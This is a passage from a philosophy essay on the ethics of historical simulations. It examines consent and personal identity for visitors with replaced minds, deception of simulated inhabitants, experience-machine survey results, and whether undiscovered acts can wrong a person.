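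The schoolchild is a different case because she can't give valid consent to anything serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that when patients have never been able to decide for themselves, medical ethics has no earlier decision to follow, so someone else must choose what would be best for them. If the patient is a child who already cares about particular people and activities, the person choosing should take these into account. By this standard, a few hours as an ordinary person of another century could be acceptable, just as parents may agree to an injection that a child dislikes, but five days of dying from plague could not be, however much she learned about 1665. Even a lesson without physical pain might be a bad idea if a nine-year-old spent the afternoon as a widow of forty and came home remembering the grief.

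### Replacing a visitor's mind

So far, Will has been a name for whatever Daniel believes he is. How much of Daniel is left in Will depends on whether, in Dainton's terms, Daniel keeps his original psychology or receives a replacement, an artificial set of memories, beliefs, wants and character. Dainton also imagines a replacement in real surroundings, where you wake up in your own bed and see your real bedroom, but with a replica of Napoleon's mind. He calls visitors with replacement psychologies "doubly deceived" because they are mistaken about their own minds as well as their environment.

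There are many possibilities between these extremes. Daniel could visit Waterloo knowing who he was, and leave when he had seen enough. He could forget only that he had entered a simulation, and keep his sense of humour and his horror of violence. Or the machine could give him the complete mind of a pious, patriotic farm labourer of 1815.

Historians would prefer the labourer, because simulating Waterloo with 22nd-century office workers would not teach them much. But the more of Daniel's mind the machine replaces, the less clear it is that the consent he signed applies to the man on the surgeon's table.

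### Whether the man who suffers is the man who signed

The television series *Severance* made a similar problem familiar. Its characters agree to an operation that keeps them from remembering their home lives at work or their work at home. When the work self of one employee, Dylan, tries to resign, his home self refuses permission.

In *Two Persons in One Man* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Bertha Manninen uses the series to teach John Locke's account of personal identity. Locke held that you are the same person as whoever did the things you can remember doing. He distinguished this from being the same man, which requires only the same living body. On his account, Dylan at work and Dylan at home are one man but two persons.

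If that is right, consent to the operation looks different. Jeremy Davis argues in *Severed Minds* (The Philosophers' Magazine) that only the outside self ever chose it. He compares the second person it creates to a slave, because that person never agreed to exist, does all the work for someone else's benefit and cannot leave. The Prindle Institute (2022) presents the opposing view that severance affects only the person who chooses it and that others shouldn't interfere. The two sides could agree about liberty and slavery and still disagree about severance, because they disagree about whether it involves one person or two.

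By Locke's test, Will is not Daniel, because he can't remember being Daniel. But in Dainton's version of the trip, the visitor remembers it after coming home, so on Sunday Daniel can remember both signing the form and losing a leg. He is therefore the same person as both the man who signed and Will, even though Will is not the same person as the man who signed. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

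Thomas Reid made this objection to Locke in 1785, also using a soldier. A general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. Many of Locke's followers reply that two stages of a life belong to the same person if a chain of overlapping memories connects them, even when the later stage doesn't directly remember the earlier one. On this view, Daniel's signature and Will's wound belong to one person, because Daniel remembers both on Sunday.

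This reply makes deleting the memories more important than it first appeared. If the operators erase the trip, no chain of memory connects Will with Daniel, unless we count the memories in Daniel's brain that Will couldn't access. Will would then be a separate person, created for the battle without being asked, much like Margery. But it is hard to believe that what a technician does after Will's death determines whether Will agreed to his amputation.

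Dainton prefers an account that avoids this result. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne argue that our survival depends on the continuity of experience rather than of memories and character. They begin with a puzzle by Bernard Williams, who in 1970 asked readers to imagine being told that they will be tortured tomorrow, and that the torturer will first replace all their memories with someone else's. Few people find the memory replacement reassuring, which suggests that they expect to be there for the torture whatever happens to their memories.

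Dainton writes in *The Phenomenal Self* that we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic psychological changes, provided that our streams of consciousness continue. Since we also survive dreamless sleep, when the stream stops, he proposes that each of us is a system of capacities for experience. A sleeper's capacities still exist when she isn't using them. On this account, the pain at Waterloo is Daniel's whether or not he remembers it. Animalists, who think that each of us is a living organism, would agree for the simpler reason that the same organism lies on the couch throughout.

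Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, raises a difficulty for the consciousness-based account. He argues that a being can have experiences without being a person, and that continuous experience isn't enough for someone to remain the same person. If so, Daniel's case could involve one subject of experience but two persons. The subject who feels the saw would have been there when Daniel signed, but Will, who has his own beliefs and reasons to refuse, would not.

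Proving that Will is Daniel would help the operators less than they might hope. If Will is somebody else, he never agreed to the wound, but if he is Daniel, he can change his mind, just as a patient who signs for an operation in the morning may call it off in the afternoon because he is the person who signed. The operators need to show that he is Daniel but is temporarily unfit to decide. Manninen compares Dylan's resignation to a dispute over a living will, and such disputes are about exactly this claim.

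### Begging to stop without knowing that there is an exit

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release. Doctors now use the term "Ulysses contract" for similar arrangements. Someone who has repeated episodes of mania may ask, while well, to be taken to hospital during the next one even if she objects.

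Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defends the authority of the earlier decision. Dworkin thinks we respect people's choices because people are entitled to shape their lives according to their own values. The more common explanation, that people know their own interests best, doesn't account for why we let them smoke when they themselves believe it is bad for them. A patient with severe dementia can no longer shape his life in this way, but he could when he wrote instructions for his care, and those instructions were part of the life he was shaping. They therefore keep their authority, even over what he wants now. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He admits that it has "austere consequences", since it requires doctors to refuse life-saving treatment to a patient who pleads for it, though he allows that they may have other reasons to treat him.

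Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. After an accident, the man begs for blood. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him if he is thinking clearly, because he has changed his mind. He thinks they should refuse if the accident has deranged the man and he would be appalled to learn of the transfusion when he recovered.

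When Will begs the surgeon to stop, the operators would like to treat him as the deranged Witness. But the deranged man lacks the general ability to run his life by a coherent set of values, and Will has it. He is a competent adult with a religion, a marriage and opinions of his own. Daniel will soon be back, and he may be furious if the operators pulled him out at the first groan, but Dworkin's argument doesn't rely on a prediction of regret. Dworkin would give the clear-headed Witness a transfusion even if everyone knew that the man would regret it tomorrow. He does suggest that a patient may have lost the ability if his choices are radically discontinuous with the values of his earlier life, but he says only "perhaps", and dementia doesn't normally give a patient a complete new outlook like Will's.

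So Will is fit to decide, but he doesn't know that he will wake up unhurt. If he knew, he might choose to endure the rest of the trip. The operators could argue that a plea based on such a large mistake isn't a real change of mind. But when people refuse something because of a mistake, we usually correct the mistake and ask them again. The operators can do this by interrupting the trip. If they won't, they can't take his silence about the exit as a wish to stay.

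Saying that Will is a new person would not help them either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that people could have something like a property right over whoever takes their place after severe dementia, but only if that successor is no longer a person, because one person may not take over another's affairs. Will is obviously a person. Seana Shiffrin's view, described in the same article, would also give him a claim. She holds that autonomy includes the ability to control one's experiences by one's own choices, so even someone with severe dementia can have a present will that deserves protection.

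The law professor Rebecca Dresser is Dworkin's best-known opponent in this debate. They disagree about a patient called Margo, whose case appears in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*. Margo had asked to forgo life-sustaining treatment once she could no longer recognize her loved ones, but by the time she catches pneumonia, she no longer identifies with that instruction. Dworkin would follow the instruction. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

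One of her reasons is that patients forget the values that led them to write the directive. Another is that people are bad at predicting how they will feel. Dresser's *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being, since many adapt to disability better than they expected. She wants doctors and families to reject options that would be painful or distressing for the patient as he is now.

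Her view gives a clearer answer for Will than for Margo, because following Margo's directive could end a life she may be enjoying, while following Daniel's form would only prolong Will's agony. The research on prediction is harder to apply. People overestimate the effect of an injury partly because they don't foresee how they will adapt, but a man whose amputation kills him overnight has no time to adapt. A healthy man choosing a trip from a catalogue could therefore easily underestimate how bad the amputation would be.

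The best reply on Dworkin's behalf uses his later distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in how one's life feels, such as enjoying oneself and avoiding boredom. Critical interests are interests in the success of what one cares about, and they can matter even if one never experiences that success. In the encyclopedia's example, a sailor loves his wooden boat, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Daniel has no critical interest in his wound, because he only wanted a rest. A historian who had spent her career trying to understand what plague victims went through might have a critical interest in her own suffering, and could reasonably complain if the operators rescued her in the first hour.

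The weight of her critical interest may also depend on how long the visit lasts. The philosopher Jeff McMahan would give priority to the earlier self over a severely demented patient, partly because the earlier self had the longer and more unified part of the life. That argument might favour the historian's earlier decision if her visit lasts five days, but if it lasts forty years, the self who wants to stop may have the greater part of her life.

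The operators could avoid much of this dispute by waking their visitors. Asking Margery whether she wished to continue would have changed the history around her, but the operators can pause a solitary simulation. Each night they could restore the historian's memory, ask whether she wanted to go back, and make her forget again if she said yes. She would be better placed to decide then than when she signed the form or while she was inside the simulation, because she would remember both the plan and the pain.

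### The other people on the battlefield

Daniel shares Waterloo with nearly 200,000 other soldiers. If they are unconscious figures in a solitary simulation, only his consent is needed. If they are instead visitors who have all signed the same form, each has accepted the risk of being hurt by the others, as boxers do.

But some of them might be inhabitants whom the company created to make the battle convincing. Will runs his bayonet into a French conscript who feels it as much as Will would, and who has no life outside the simulation to wake up to. Daniel consented only for himself, so his consent can't justify hurting the conscript, just as an agreement between two duellists can't justify shooting a passer-by. The conscript is in the same position as Margery, except that he is dying for somebody's holiday rather than for research.

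Daniel still bears some responsibility, even though he had forgotten everything. He knew when he signed that he would become a man who kills people, and he could have asked whether any of them would be conscious. Someone who gets drunk knowing he will have to drive home is in a similar position.

The company might still have excellent reviews, since its customers come home unhurt and many may be grateful for the experience. But those reviews would not include the views of the French people in the simulation.

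### What a visitor would have to agree to

The historian, here called Ruth, wants to live through a plague victim's last five days in 1665, in a brain-fed simulation that she believes throughout is real. Her consent could plausibly cover this, but only if the arrangements were demanding.

Ruth would have to be a competent adult, under no pressure from her university, and everyone around her in the simulation would have to be unconscious. The consent form would have to describe the swellings, the locked door, the grief for children she will believe she has buried, and the certainty that she is about to die. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires a decision the person actually made with those circumstances in mind, so it isn't enough for the operators to say that Ruth is the sort of scholar who would have wanted to know.

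Reading a form may not be enough either. The operators could first give her an hour of the fever and let her remember it, so that she has some idea of what she is agreeing to. They should measure the trip's length by how long it will feel to her. They should preserve her memory of the trip unless she has a good reason to want it gone, since on a memory-based account of identity that memory may be what connects her with the woman who suffered.

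Finally, Ruth would need a way to withdraw that doesn't depend on knowing there is an exit. Waking her each night would provide one. Between wakings, someone with no stake in the research should watch her and end the trip if the pain passes a limit she set beforehand or is clearly worse than anything she was told to expect. If she begs for it to stop, the observer should wake her and ask whether she wants to continue, even if she said in advance that she would beg. She may find the interruption annoying, but she can choose to go back.

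These conditions would let one person experience a few terrible days of the past without anyone being wronged, but they wouldn't let historians re-create all of plague-year London with conscious people. That would take several hundred thousand volunteers, many of whom would have to be babies, and real babies can't volunteer. An adult could agree to have her mind replaced with a baby's, but her consent would do little for the baby, who couldn't beg, or understand the question if the operators woke it.

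## People who take a made world for the original one

Unlike Daniel and Ruth, Margery never asked the operators to mislead her, and Dainton's objection from deception is about people like her. The inhabitants of a simulation believe their lives are ordinary. As Dainton states the objection, the simulators deliberately create and maintain this false belief, which is clearly wrong. In an ancestor simulation, the simulators deceive billions of people over thousands of years of simulated time.

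Simulators don't have to deceive the people they simulate unless they want a faithful copy of 1665. Dainton leaves open how much weight the objection carries. It might persuade future simulators to hold back, or they might accept that the deception is wrong but judge that "the boon of existence" outweighs it. He is predicting what they might think, and they could be mistaken. To judge whether they are, we need to know what they do to Margery and how much of what she believes is false.

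### Lies, false evidence and silence

A man selling a damp house lies if he tells the buyer the walls are dry. If he paints over the stains, he says nothing false, but he arranges the evidence so that she will reach a false conclusion. He may also keep quiet about stains that have always been behind the wardrobe. Some people would call that dishonest, and others would say she should have looked.

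Simulators rarely lie to Margery in the strict sense, because they never speak to her. In a communal simulation, her neighbours speak for themselves and mean what they say, but in an individual simulation the program produces every sentence she hears. The husband who tells her he loves her does not exist, and the simulators are responsible for his words, which is hard to distinguish from forging a love letter.

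Kant thought that one could sometimes mislead people without wronging them. If a man packs his bags so that onlookers will think he is leaving on a journey, they can't complain, because they had no right to know his plans. A simulator might say that she too has only set things out for people to see. But the onlookers can forget about the luggage, whereas Margery has to live among the misleading evidence and base every decision on it.

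Some simulators might not plant any false evidence. Dainton describes artificial worlds whose designers never interfere after creating them. Suppose the designers start with a young planet and wait until people evolve there and dig up fossils. The fossils come from animals that lived and died in that world. A person who concludes that nobody made the planet is wrong, but the designers haven't forged any evidence or told her anything.

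Descartes set a stricter standard. He argued that God would be a deceiver if material things didn't exist and he had given us a strong inclination to believe in them and no way of finding out the truth. On this view, a silent maker deceives people if she designs minds that are bound to draw the wrong conclusion, though it is less clear that she does if their minds evolved without her planning it. Her silence may still be wrong, because some people have a duty to correct false beliefs that others could leave alone. A doctor, for example, must tell a patient about a treatable tumour. A simulator who could cure Margery is in the doctor's position, at least once the fever starts.

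The makers of a historical simulation do more than keep quiet about its origin, because they also have to create false evidence of a past. A young planet left to itself would never produce the London of Charles II, so they have to copy the city in at some date, complete with old houses, parish registers and adults who remember their childhoods. If the program starts in the summer of 1660, the churchyards will already contain the bones of apparent victims of the 1625 plague, though nobody in this London died in it.

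In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse argued that God could have made the world recently with the fossils already in the rocks, because any working world must show traces of a past. A full-grown tree, for instance, would have rings even if it had just been created. The clergyman and novelist Charles Kingsley replied that he couldn't believe God had written "one enormous and superfluous lie" on the rocks. Gosse's argument partly excuses the simulators, since a copy of London has to include old houses whether or not anyone wants to deceive the tenants. But the historians do want to deceive them. They need Margery to believe the plague of 1625 happened, because people who had never heard of plague would behave differently when it came.

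Planting memories is a more thorough deception than planting bones. Margery can check her memory of Kent only against her other memories and the records that the simulators supplied with them, whereas someone who receives a forged letter can examine the ink or write to the supposed sender.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, distinguish deceiving an artificial mind from brainwashing it. They imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers want to be sure she is safe to sell. The makers repeatedly give her the false impression that she has escaped into the real world, to see how she behaves. This is deception, because she draws the conclusion herself. The makers also delete beliefs they don't want her to have, which Bradley and Saad count as brainwashing because it bypasses the normal ways she forms beliefs.

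Simulators who give Margery memories of a childhood in Kent when they create her as an adult are putting beliefs into her directly. They could say that she had no earlier beliefs to override and that nobody can begin life as an adult without some memories. Bostrom's director can't say this when he edits the brains of people who notice something odd, because they already have minds of their own and have correctly detected a flaw in the simulation.

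### What Margery gets right

To see how badly the simulators mislead Margery, suppose that her simulation is computer-run and communal, and that it started in the summer of 1660. In August 1665 she believes the following:

- There is an oak table in her kitchen. This is true if Chalmers is right about simulated objects.
- Her swelling hurts. This is true if she is conscious at all.
- Her husband loves her. This is true if he does.
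- Her son was born in the spring of 1661. This is true by the calendar of her own world.
- The year is 1665. This is true by the same calendar and false by the simulators' one.
- She grew up in Kent. This is false, because the simulation started when she was already an adult.
- Plague killed thousands of Londoners in 1625. This is true of the original city and false of hers.
- Only God decides whether she recovers. This is false, or at least it leaves out the historians.
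- There is no cure. This is false.

Chalmers argues in his 2005 essay *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that tables in a simulated world are real. Physicists describe what particles do, and leave open what they consist of. If physicists discovered that every particle is a vibrating string, nobody would conclude that there are no tables. Chalmers thinks that if they discovered instead that every particle is a pattern of bits in a computer, we should likewise say that tables exist and consist of bits. Margery's table holds up her plates and burns if she puts it on the fire. It is also the sort of thing that she and everyone she knows have always meant by "table". Her belief that she has a table is therefore true, and she has no beliefs about bits that could be false.

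Dainton draws on this argument when he considers the charge that simulators deceive whole populations. He thinks that people in a lasting, communal simulation are right to believe that they live in a world. They interact with one another and can agree or disagree about objects that anyone can inspect. When a kitchen is empty, for example, the machine still stores the information that would show the table to anyone who walked in. By contrast, he compares the subject of an individual simulation to someone with a lasting and lifelike delusion, whose surroundings don't extend beyond her own consciousness.

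That comparison may understate how real the furniture is. If a table is real because a computer keeps track of it and gives it the right effects, it could be just as real in an individual simulation, which has only one person in it, though the husband would be missing.

Some philosophers would say that a digital table is only a representation of a table. On their view, the simulators have deceived Margery about nearly everything she sees. This would make little difference to her daily life, since she can still eat her dinner at the table. Chalmers accepts that his argument doesn't apply to someone who has recently entered a simulation, because she learned the word "table" from tables that weren't digital. On his view, then, a visitor who keeps her own mind but forgets entering the simulation is more mistaken about the objects around her than Margery is.

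The beliefs about the past are harder to defend as true. Dainton suggests that if a simulated world closely resembles the original, its people are at worst living in something like a work of fiction, and aren't greatly deceived about the world's basic character. His example is religious believers, who could go on trusting their scriptures if the events in them had happened in the original world. Margery could still believe most of her Bible on this view. She could also believe that the plague of 1625 happened, but it would have happened to other Londoners in the original world.

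But a close resemblance doesn't make the last two beliefs on the list true. In the original 1665, no human being was running the plague and nobody knew how to treat it, whereas in the copy somebody is running it and could stop it. The more faithfully the simulators reproduce the original, the more thoroughly they mislead Margery about this, because everything she sees fits a world in which they don't exist.

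These beliefs also have the most influence on what she does. She puts a roasted onion on the swelling, prays, and searches her conscience for the sin she thinks caused it. She doesn't appeal to the historians because she doesn't know they exist.

### One man among actors

In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank sells insurance in a small seaside town. He doesn't know that the town is a television set under an enormous dome, that everybody else in it is an actor, or that viewers have been watching him since he was born. Dainton counts the town as an artificial world, although it involves no simulated experience. Truman's tables are made of wood, so they are real whether or not Chalmers is right that simulated objects are real.

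Truman is mistaken about the people around him. His wife is playing a part. His best friend promises never to lie to him while repeating lines that the producer feeds him through an earpiece. When Truman was a boy, the producer staged his father's drowning so that he would be too frightened of water to leave the island. Margery is mostly right about the people around her but wrong about what kind of place they all live in. Her husband has never lied to her about their marriage, and her neighbours are as frightened as they look.

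Most of us would probably find Truman's discovery more painful, because he has to wonder whether anyone has ever liked him. If Margery and her husband learned the truth together, they would be astonished and perhaps very angry, but they would still be married.

Dainton points out that an entire population could be as ignorant as Truman. He mentions *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the Earth is a computer built by aliens and the people on it don't know. Nobody in such a world is making a fool of anybody else there, which removes some of the humiliation. But the deception isn't necessarily milder, because people outside still know the truth and watch those who don't. The historians following Margery's last days are in much the same position as Truman's audience, though they may have better motives.

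Truman also has a much better chance of finding out. Any of his neighbours could tell him, and one of them tries. A studio light falls out of the sky in front of his house, and he eventually sails to the edge of the set and leaves by a door. Margery's neighbours don't know the secret, and competent simulators won't leave clues like the falling light. Truman can therefore blame everyone who kept the secret from him, while Margery can blame only the simulators, because nobody else could have told her.

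Before Truman goes through the door, the producer tells him there is no more truth outside than inside, and that he has nothing to fear if he stays. This might be good advice, but Truman leaves anyway, and few viewers hope he will turn back.

### Would people rather know?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) sets out a more controlled version of Truman's choice. Scientists offer to float you in a tank, attach electrodes to your brain and give you any experiences you want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While in the tank, you will think it is all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel. We want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of someone who solves a puzzle in a dream,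 then wakes up and finds it still unsolved.

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested a shorter version, and 71 percent of subjects preferred reality. But people have many reasons for refusing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study had ignored the terms of the offer, for instance by worrying that the machine might break. Another 9 percent objected that coming out every two years, as Nozick's first version requires, would be depressing.

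De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were simply reluctant to abandon the lives they had, so he reversed the experiment. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a stranger coming to their door one Saturday morning. The stranger explains that, because of a mix-up, their brains have been in an experience machine all along, and asks whether they would like to leave. In the wording given in the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), the operators will delete the memory of this conversation if the person stays.

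De Brigard asked students to imagine choosing between staying in a machine and leaving it for their real lives. Twenty-four students read each version of the story. When it didn't describe their real lives, 54 percent chose to leave. When they were really in a maximum-security prison, 3 of the 24 chose to leave. When they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half chose to stay. De Brigard also tried a version in which the life outside was nothing like the one they knew, and 59 percent stayed.

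He concluded that people mainly want to keep the life they are used to, whether virtual or real. He defends the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also suggests that people avoid the machine because they dislike risk.

In 2011 Basil Smith criticized De Brigard for using very small groups, of 24 people each, and for saying too little about how he ran the experiment. Smith's own survey, with a more varied group of people in two countries, nevertheless gave a similar result, with 71 percent choosing to stay when leaving meant starting a new life. His more interesting objection was that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, so a student who turns down a life in Monaco may be doing it to stay with her family.

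Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also objects that De Brigard wanted to remove people's bias towards the life they already have, but his version puts that life in the machine, so the bias favours the machine. Weijers had tried to avoid this bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris must now choose one of them for good, and he will forget having chosen. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine, and just over half of Weijers's respondents thought he should pick it. When Rowland repeated the survey but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Of the eight who didn't, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

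In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later tested the importance of relationships. He offered Americans a place in a machine for one person, and told a second group that their families and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Survey | The choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original machine, or reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or a real life in prison | 24 | 13% |
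| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or an undescribed real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or a real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | A personal machine, or reality | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 32% |

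The simplest reading of these figures is that people care about several things at once. They would like their lives to be real, but many would give that up to avoid prison or an empty house. This is roughly Rowland's explanation of De Brigard's results. It also suggests that many inhabitants of a pleasant communal simulation wouldn't want to leave if they learned the truth, because the people they love are there too.

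It is hard to say whether people in a made world would want to learn the truth, because nobody in these surveys could choose to know it and stay. De Brigard's students could either leave or stay and forget what they had been told. A woman who would stay for her children but would like to remember the truth has to give the same answer as a woman who wishes she had never been told. Boris, the man in Rowland's survey, forgets his choice either way. Rowland's respondents thought it better for him to be right in believing that he was in reality, even though he would never notice the difference. But his machine apparently gives him only the experience of having friends, so they may have wanted real friends for him more than true beliefs.

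Even if most people preferred ignorance, the simulators would not know whether Margery did. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decide against the genetic test, but nobody has made that decision for them by hiding the test.

Margery's choice would also differ from anything in the table. De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when the prison was outside it. For Margery, the locked house and the fever are inside the machine, and anyone who would accept a false life to avoid prison would presumably accept a real one to avoid the plague. She therefore has a practical reason to want to know, which doesn't depend on valuing reality for its own sake.

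### Whether existence makes up for it

The simulators might argue that the gift of existence outweighs the deception. If Margery's five years before the fever were mostly happy, they might say that she has benefited from the arrangement.

Bradley and Saad consider the same defence for Emma's makers. The makers could argue that her life is good on the whole and that, because they had to test her, the realistic alternative was not to create her at all. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If you steal $1,000 from a colleague, you can't justify it by pointing out that you once helped her get a large pay rise. Giving the money back would be a good idea, but you would still have wronged her.

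A simulator could object that the theft and the pay rise are separate acts, whereas Margery couldn't have had her life without the deception. But once she existed, the simulators could have told her the truth without ending her life, just as they could have cured her. They would have lost only their re-enactment of 1665, which was never for her benefit.

They might retreat to the weaker claim that deceiving her wrongs her but is worth it overall. If that is right, Margery still has a complaint, and the simulators owe her at least an explanation, which they are determined not to give her.

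Bradley and Saad note that even people who reject Kant's view that lying is always wrong can object to deception on this scale when it isn't mainly for the deceived person's benefit. That condition leaves some room for kinder simulators, such as the makers of a peaceful world who keep quiet because the truth would make its people miserable and be of no use to them. These makers would be acting paternalistically, and they might be wrong about the misery, since many of De Brigard's students were content to stay. But their deception would be much easier to forgive than that of the plague historians, who keep quiet for the sake of their research.

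Margery could probably forgive the historians for not telling her that her table is made of bits. She has much more reason to resent their letting her think that nobody could help her. They could put that right without telling her anything, by curing her during the night. She would then have another false belief, that God or the onion had cured her, but it is hard to imagine her complaining.

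## Wrongs that the victim never discovers

Margery will never complain about the historians, because she will die without learning that they exist. A simulator might reason that what she doesn't know can't hurt her, and that if she isn't hurt, she isn't wronged. The first claim is about harm and the second is about wrong, so one could be true and the other false. Both are easier to test on secrets between ordinary people, which we all have some practice in judging.

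### Friends who laugh behind his back

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. Nagel thinks this is a misfortune for the man even though he never finds out and never suffers for it.

Nagel was asking whether death is bad for the person who dies, and wanted examples of evils that nobody feels. His argument depends on what happens if the betrayed man finds out. The man will be miserable, and we will think he has good reason to be. But if betrayal is bad only because discovering it hurts, nothing bad had happened to him until he became upset, and it is hard to see what he is upset about. Nagel finds it more natural to say that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed.

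Nagel argues that a misfortune need not be in the victim's mind, because some goods and evils are relations between a person and circumstances outside him. His example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. The injured man doesn't mind, but we pity him because we compare his state with what he was and could have been.

The friends wrong the man most clearly by betraying and mocking him. It is less clear that they wrong him merely by despising him. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) is divided on whether a belief can wrong the person it is about, because one of its two authors doubts that it can if the believer never acts on it or reveals it. A historian who privately thinks Margery a fool may therefore not have wronged her, but this doubt doesn't excuse a historian who runs her world, because running it is an action that affects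 her.

### The case for the experience requirement

James Griffin coined the term "experience requirement" for the view that something can make a person's life go better or worse for her only if it affects her experience. Many people find this plausible. According to *Death Notes for December 1*, the notes for a philosophy class at Pomona College, most of the students sided against Nagel and thought that if your friends always behave as though they like you, you are about as well off as if they really did.

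Shelly Kagan offered one of the best defences of this view in the 1990s. He imagined a businessman who dies happy, falsely believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his firm is sound. Few of us would want that life, but Kagan suggests that how well a life goes may be a different matter from how well off the person living it is. How well off the man is should depend only on his body and mind, and the deception has changed neither. We can call his life sad, and wish our children a different one, without saying that the deception made him worse off.

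A defender can also answer Nagel's question about why discovery hurts. We care about many things that aren't bad for us. A father who learns that his daughter was seriously ill abroad last month is upset because the illness was bad for her, and it doesn't follow that he was worse off before he found out. In the same way, the betrayed man may care about having loyal friends even if their disloyalty did him no harm. His situation is also hard to imagine as Nagel describes it. In real life, friends who despised him would show it through a cold look or a forgotten invitation, and we may pity him because we expect this to make him suffer.

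These replies make the experience requirement a serious view, though they don't prove it. Most people in the surveys about Boris chose reality for him even when he would be equally happy in the machine. Kagan could say that they were choosing the life they thought was better, which need not be the one in which Boris himself is better off, but many of them would probably reject the distinction.

Suppose the experience requirement is true. The simulator's argument would then go like this:

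1. Nothing harms a person unless it affects her experience.
2. An act that she never discovers, and that has no other effect on her, doesn't affect her experience.
3. So it doesn't harm her.
4. An act wrongs a person only if it harms her.
5. So it doesn't wrong her.

Kagan's defence supports step 1 but doesn't address step 4. Someone could agree with Kagan that the businessman was no worse off and still say that his wife owed him the truth. Nagel disputes step 1, but disputing step 4 is enough to defend the unaware victim's complaint. The next cases are objections to step 4.

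### A nap in someone else's bed

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines that while you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace, and you never find out. Ripstein claims that the stranger wrongs you although he does you no harm.

If you had given him permission to sleep in your bed, you would have had no complaint, though the physical events would have been identical. The wrong must therefore be that he made a decision about your property that was yours to make. Ripstein thinks each of us is entitled to make such decisions about our own body and property, and he calls this entitlement sovereignty.

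The danger of strangers who break into houses doesn't seem to fully explain our objection to the nap, since there are similar cases without an intruder. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, borrows one from Philippa Foot, in which someone promises not to photograph a person, then secretly does so and is never found out. Kirkpatrick adds a case of his own, in which a man is about to pay a £50 debt when his creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature and pays himself exactly £50. The debtor ends up no poorer than he would have been, but the creditor has made a decision that wasn't his to make.

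Kirkpatrick explains these cases with David Owens's idea that, besides our interest in what happens to us, we have an interest in having the authority to permit or forbid it, and that this authority matters to us for its own sake. The creditor disregards the debtor's authority even though the debtor's bank balance ends up the same as it would have anyway.

Ripstein used the nap example to argue against the harm principle, which says that the law may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He wanted to replace it with a principle of sovereignty. *Sovereignty and Consent* defends a more moderate view, that the two principles complement each other and neither has priority. This view fits Margery's case because she has complaints about both harm and sovereignty.

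Some wrongs without harm have a less personal explanation. In *The Wrongness of Rape*, Gardner and Shute (2000) describe an estate agent who uses a client's keys to take forgotten clothes from the client's attic and give them to a charity shop. The client never notices and would never have worn them again. Gardner and Shute think the agent still violates the client's property rights. The client has those rights, in their view, even over clothes he has no use for, because everyone benefits from a system in which owners decide what happens to their things. If all undiscovered wrongs were like this one, it would be doubtful whether Margery is wronged, because she and her simulators have never shared a system of rules.

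### A rape that nobody discovers

In Gardner and Shute's main case, a man rapes a woman who is unconscious from drink or drugs. He causes no injury, she never learns of it, and he dies soon afterwards without telling anyone. They count something as harm only if it makes a person's life worse. Her life goes on as before, so the rape doesn't harm her by this definition, but they still regard it as a very serious wrong. Kirkpatrick notes that this view is widely shared.

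Gardner and Shute's argument resembles Nagel's but is about wrongs rather than misfortunes. A woman who knows that someone has raped her may feel humiliated and lose her trust in other people. They insist that these reactions are reasonable. But the reactions could not be reasonable if they were all that made the rape wrong, so something else must already have made it wrong. In their view, harm makes a rape far worse but isn't what makes it wrong.

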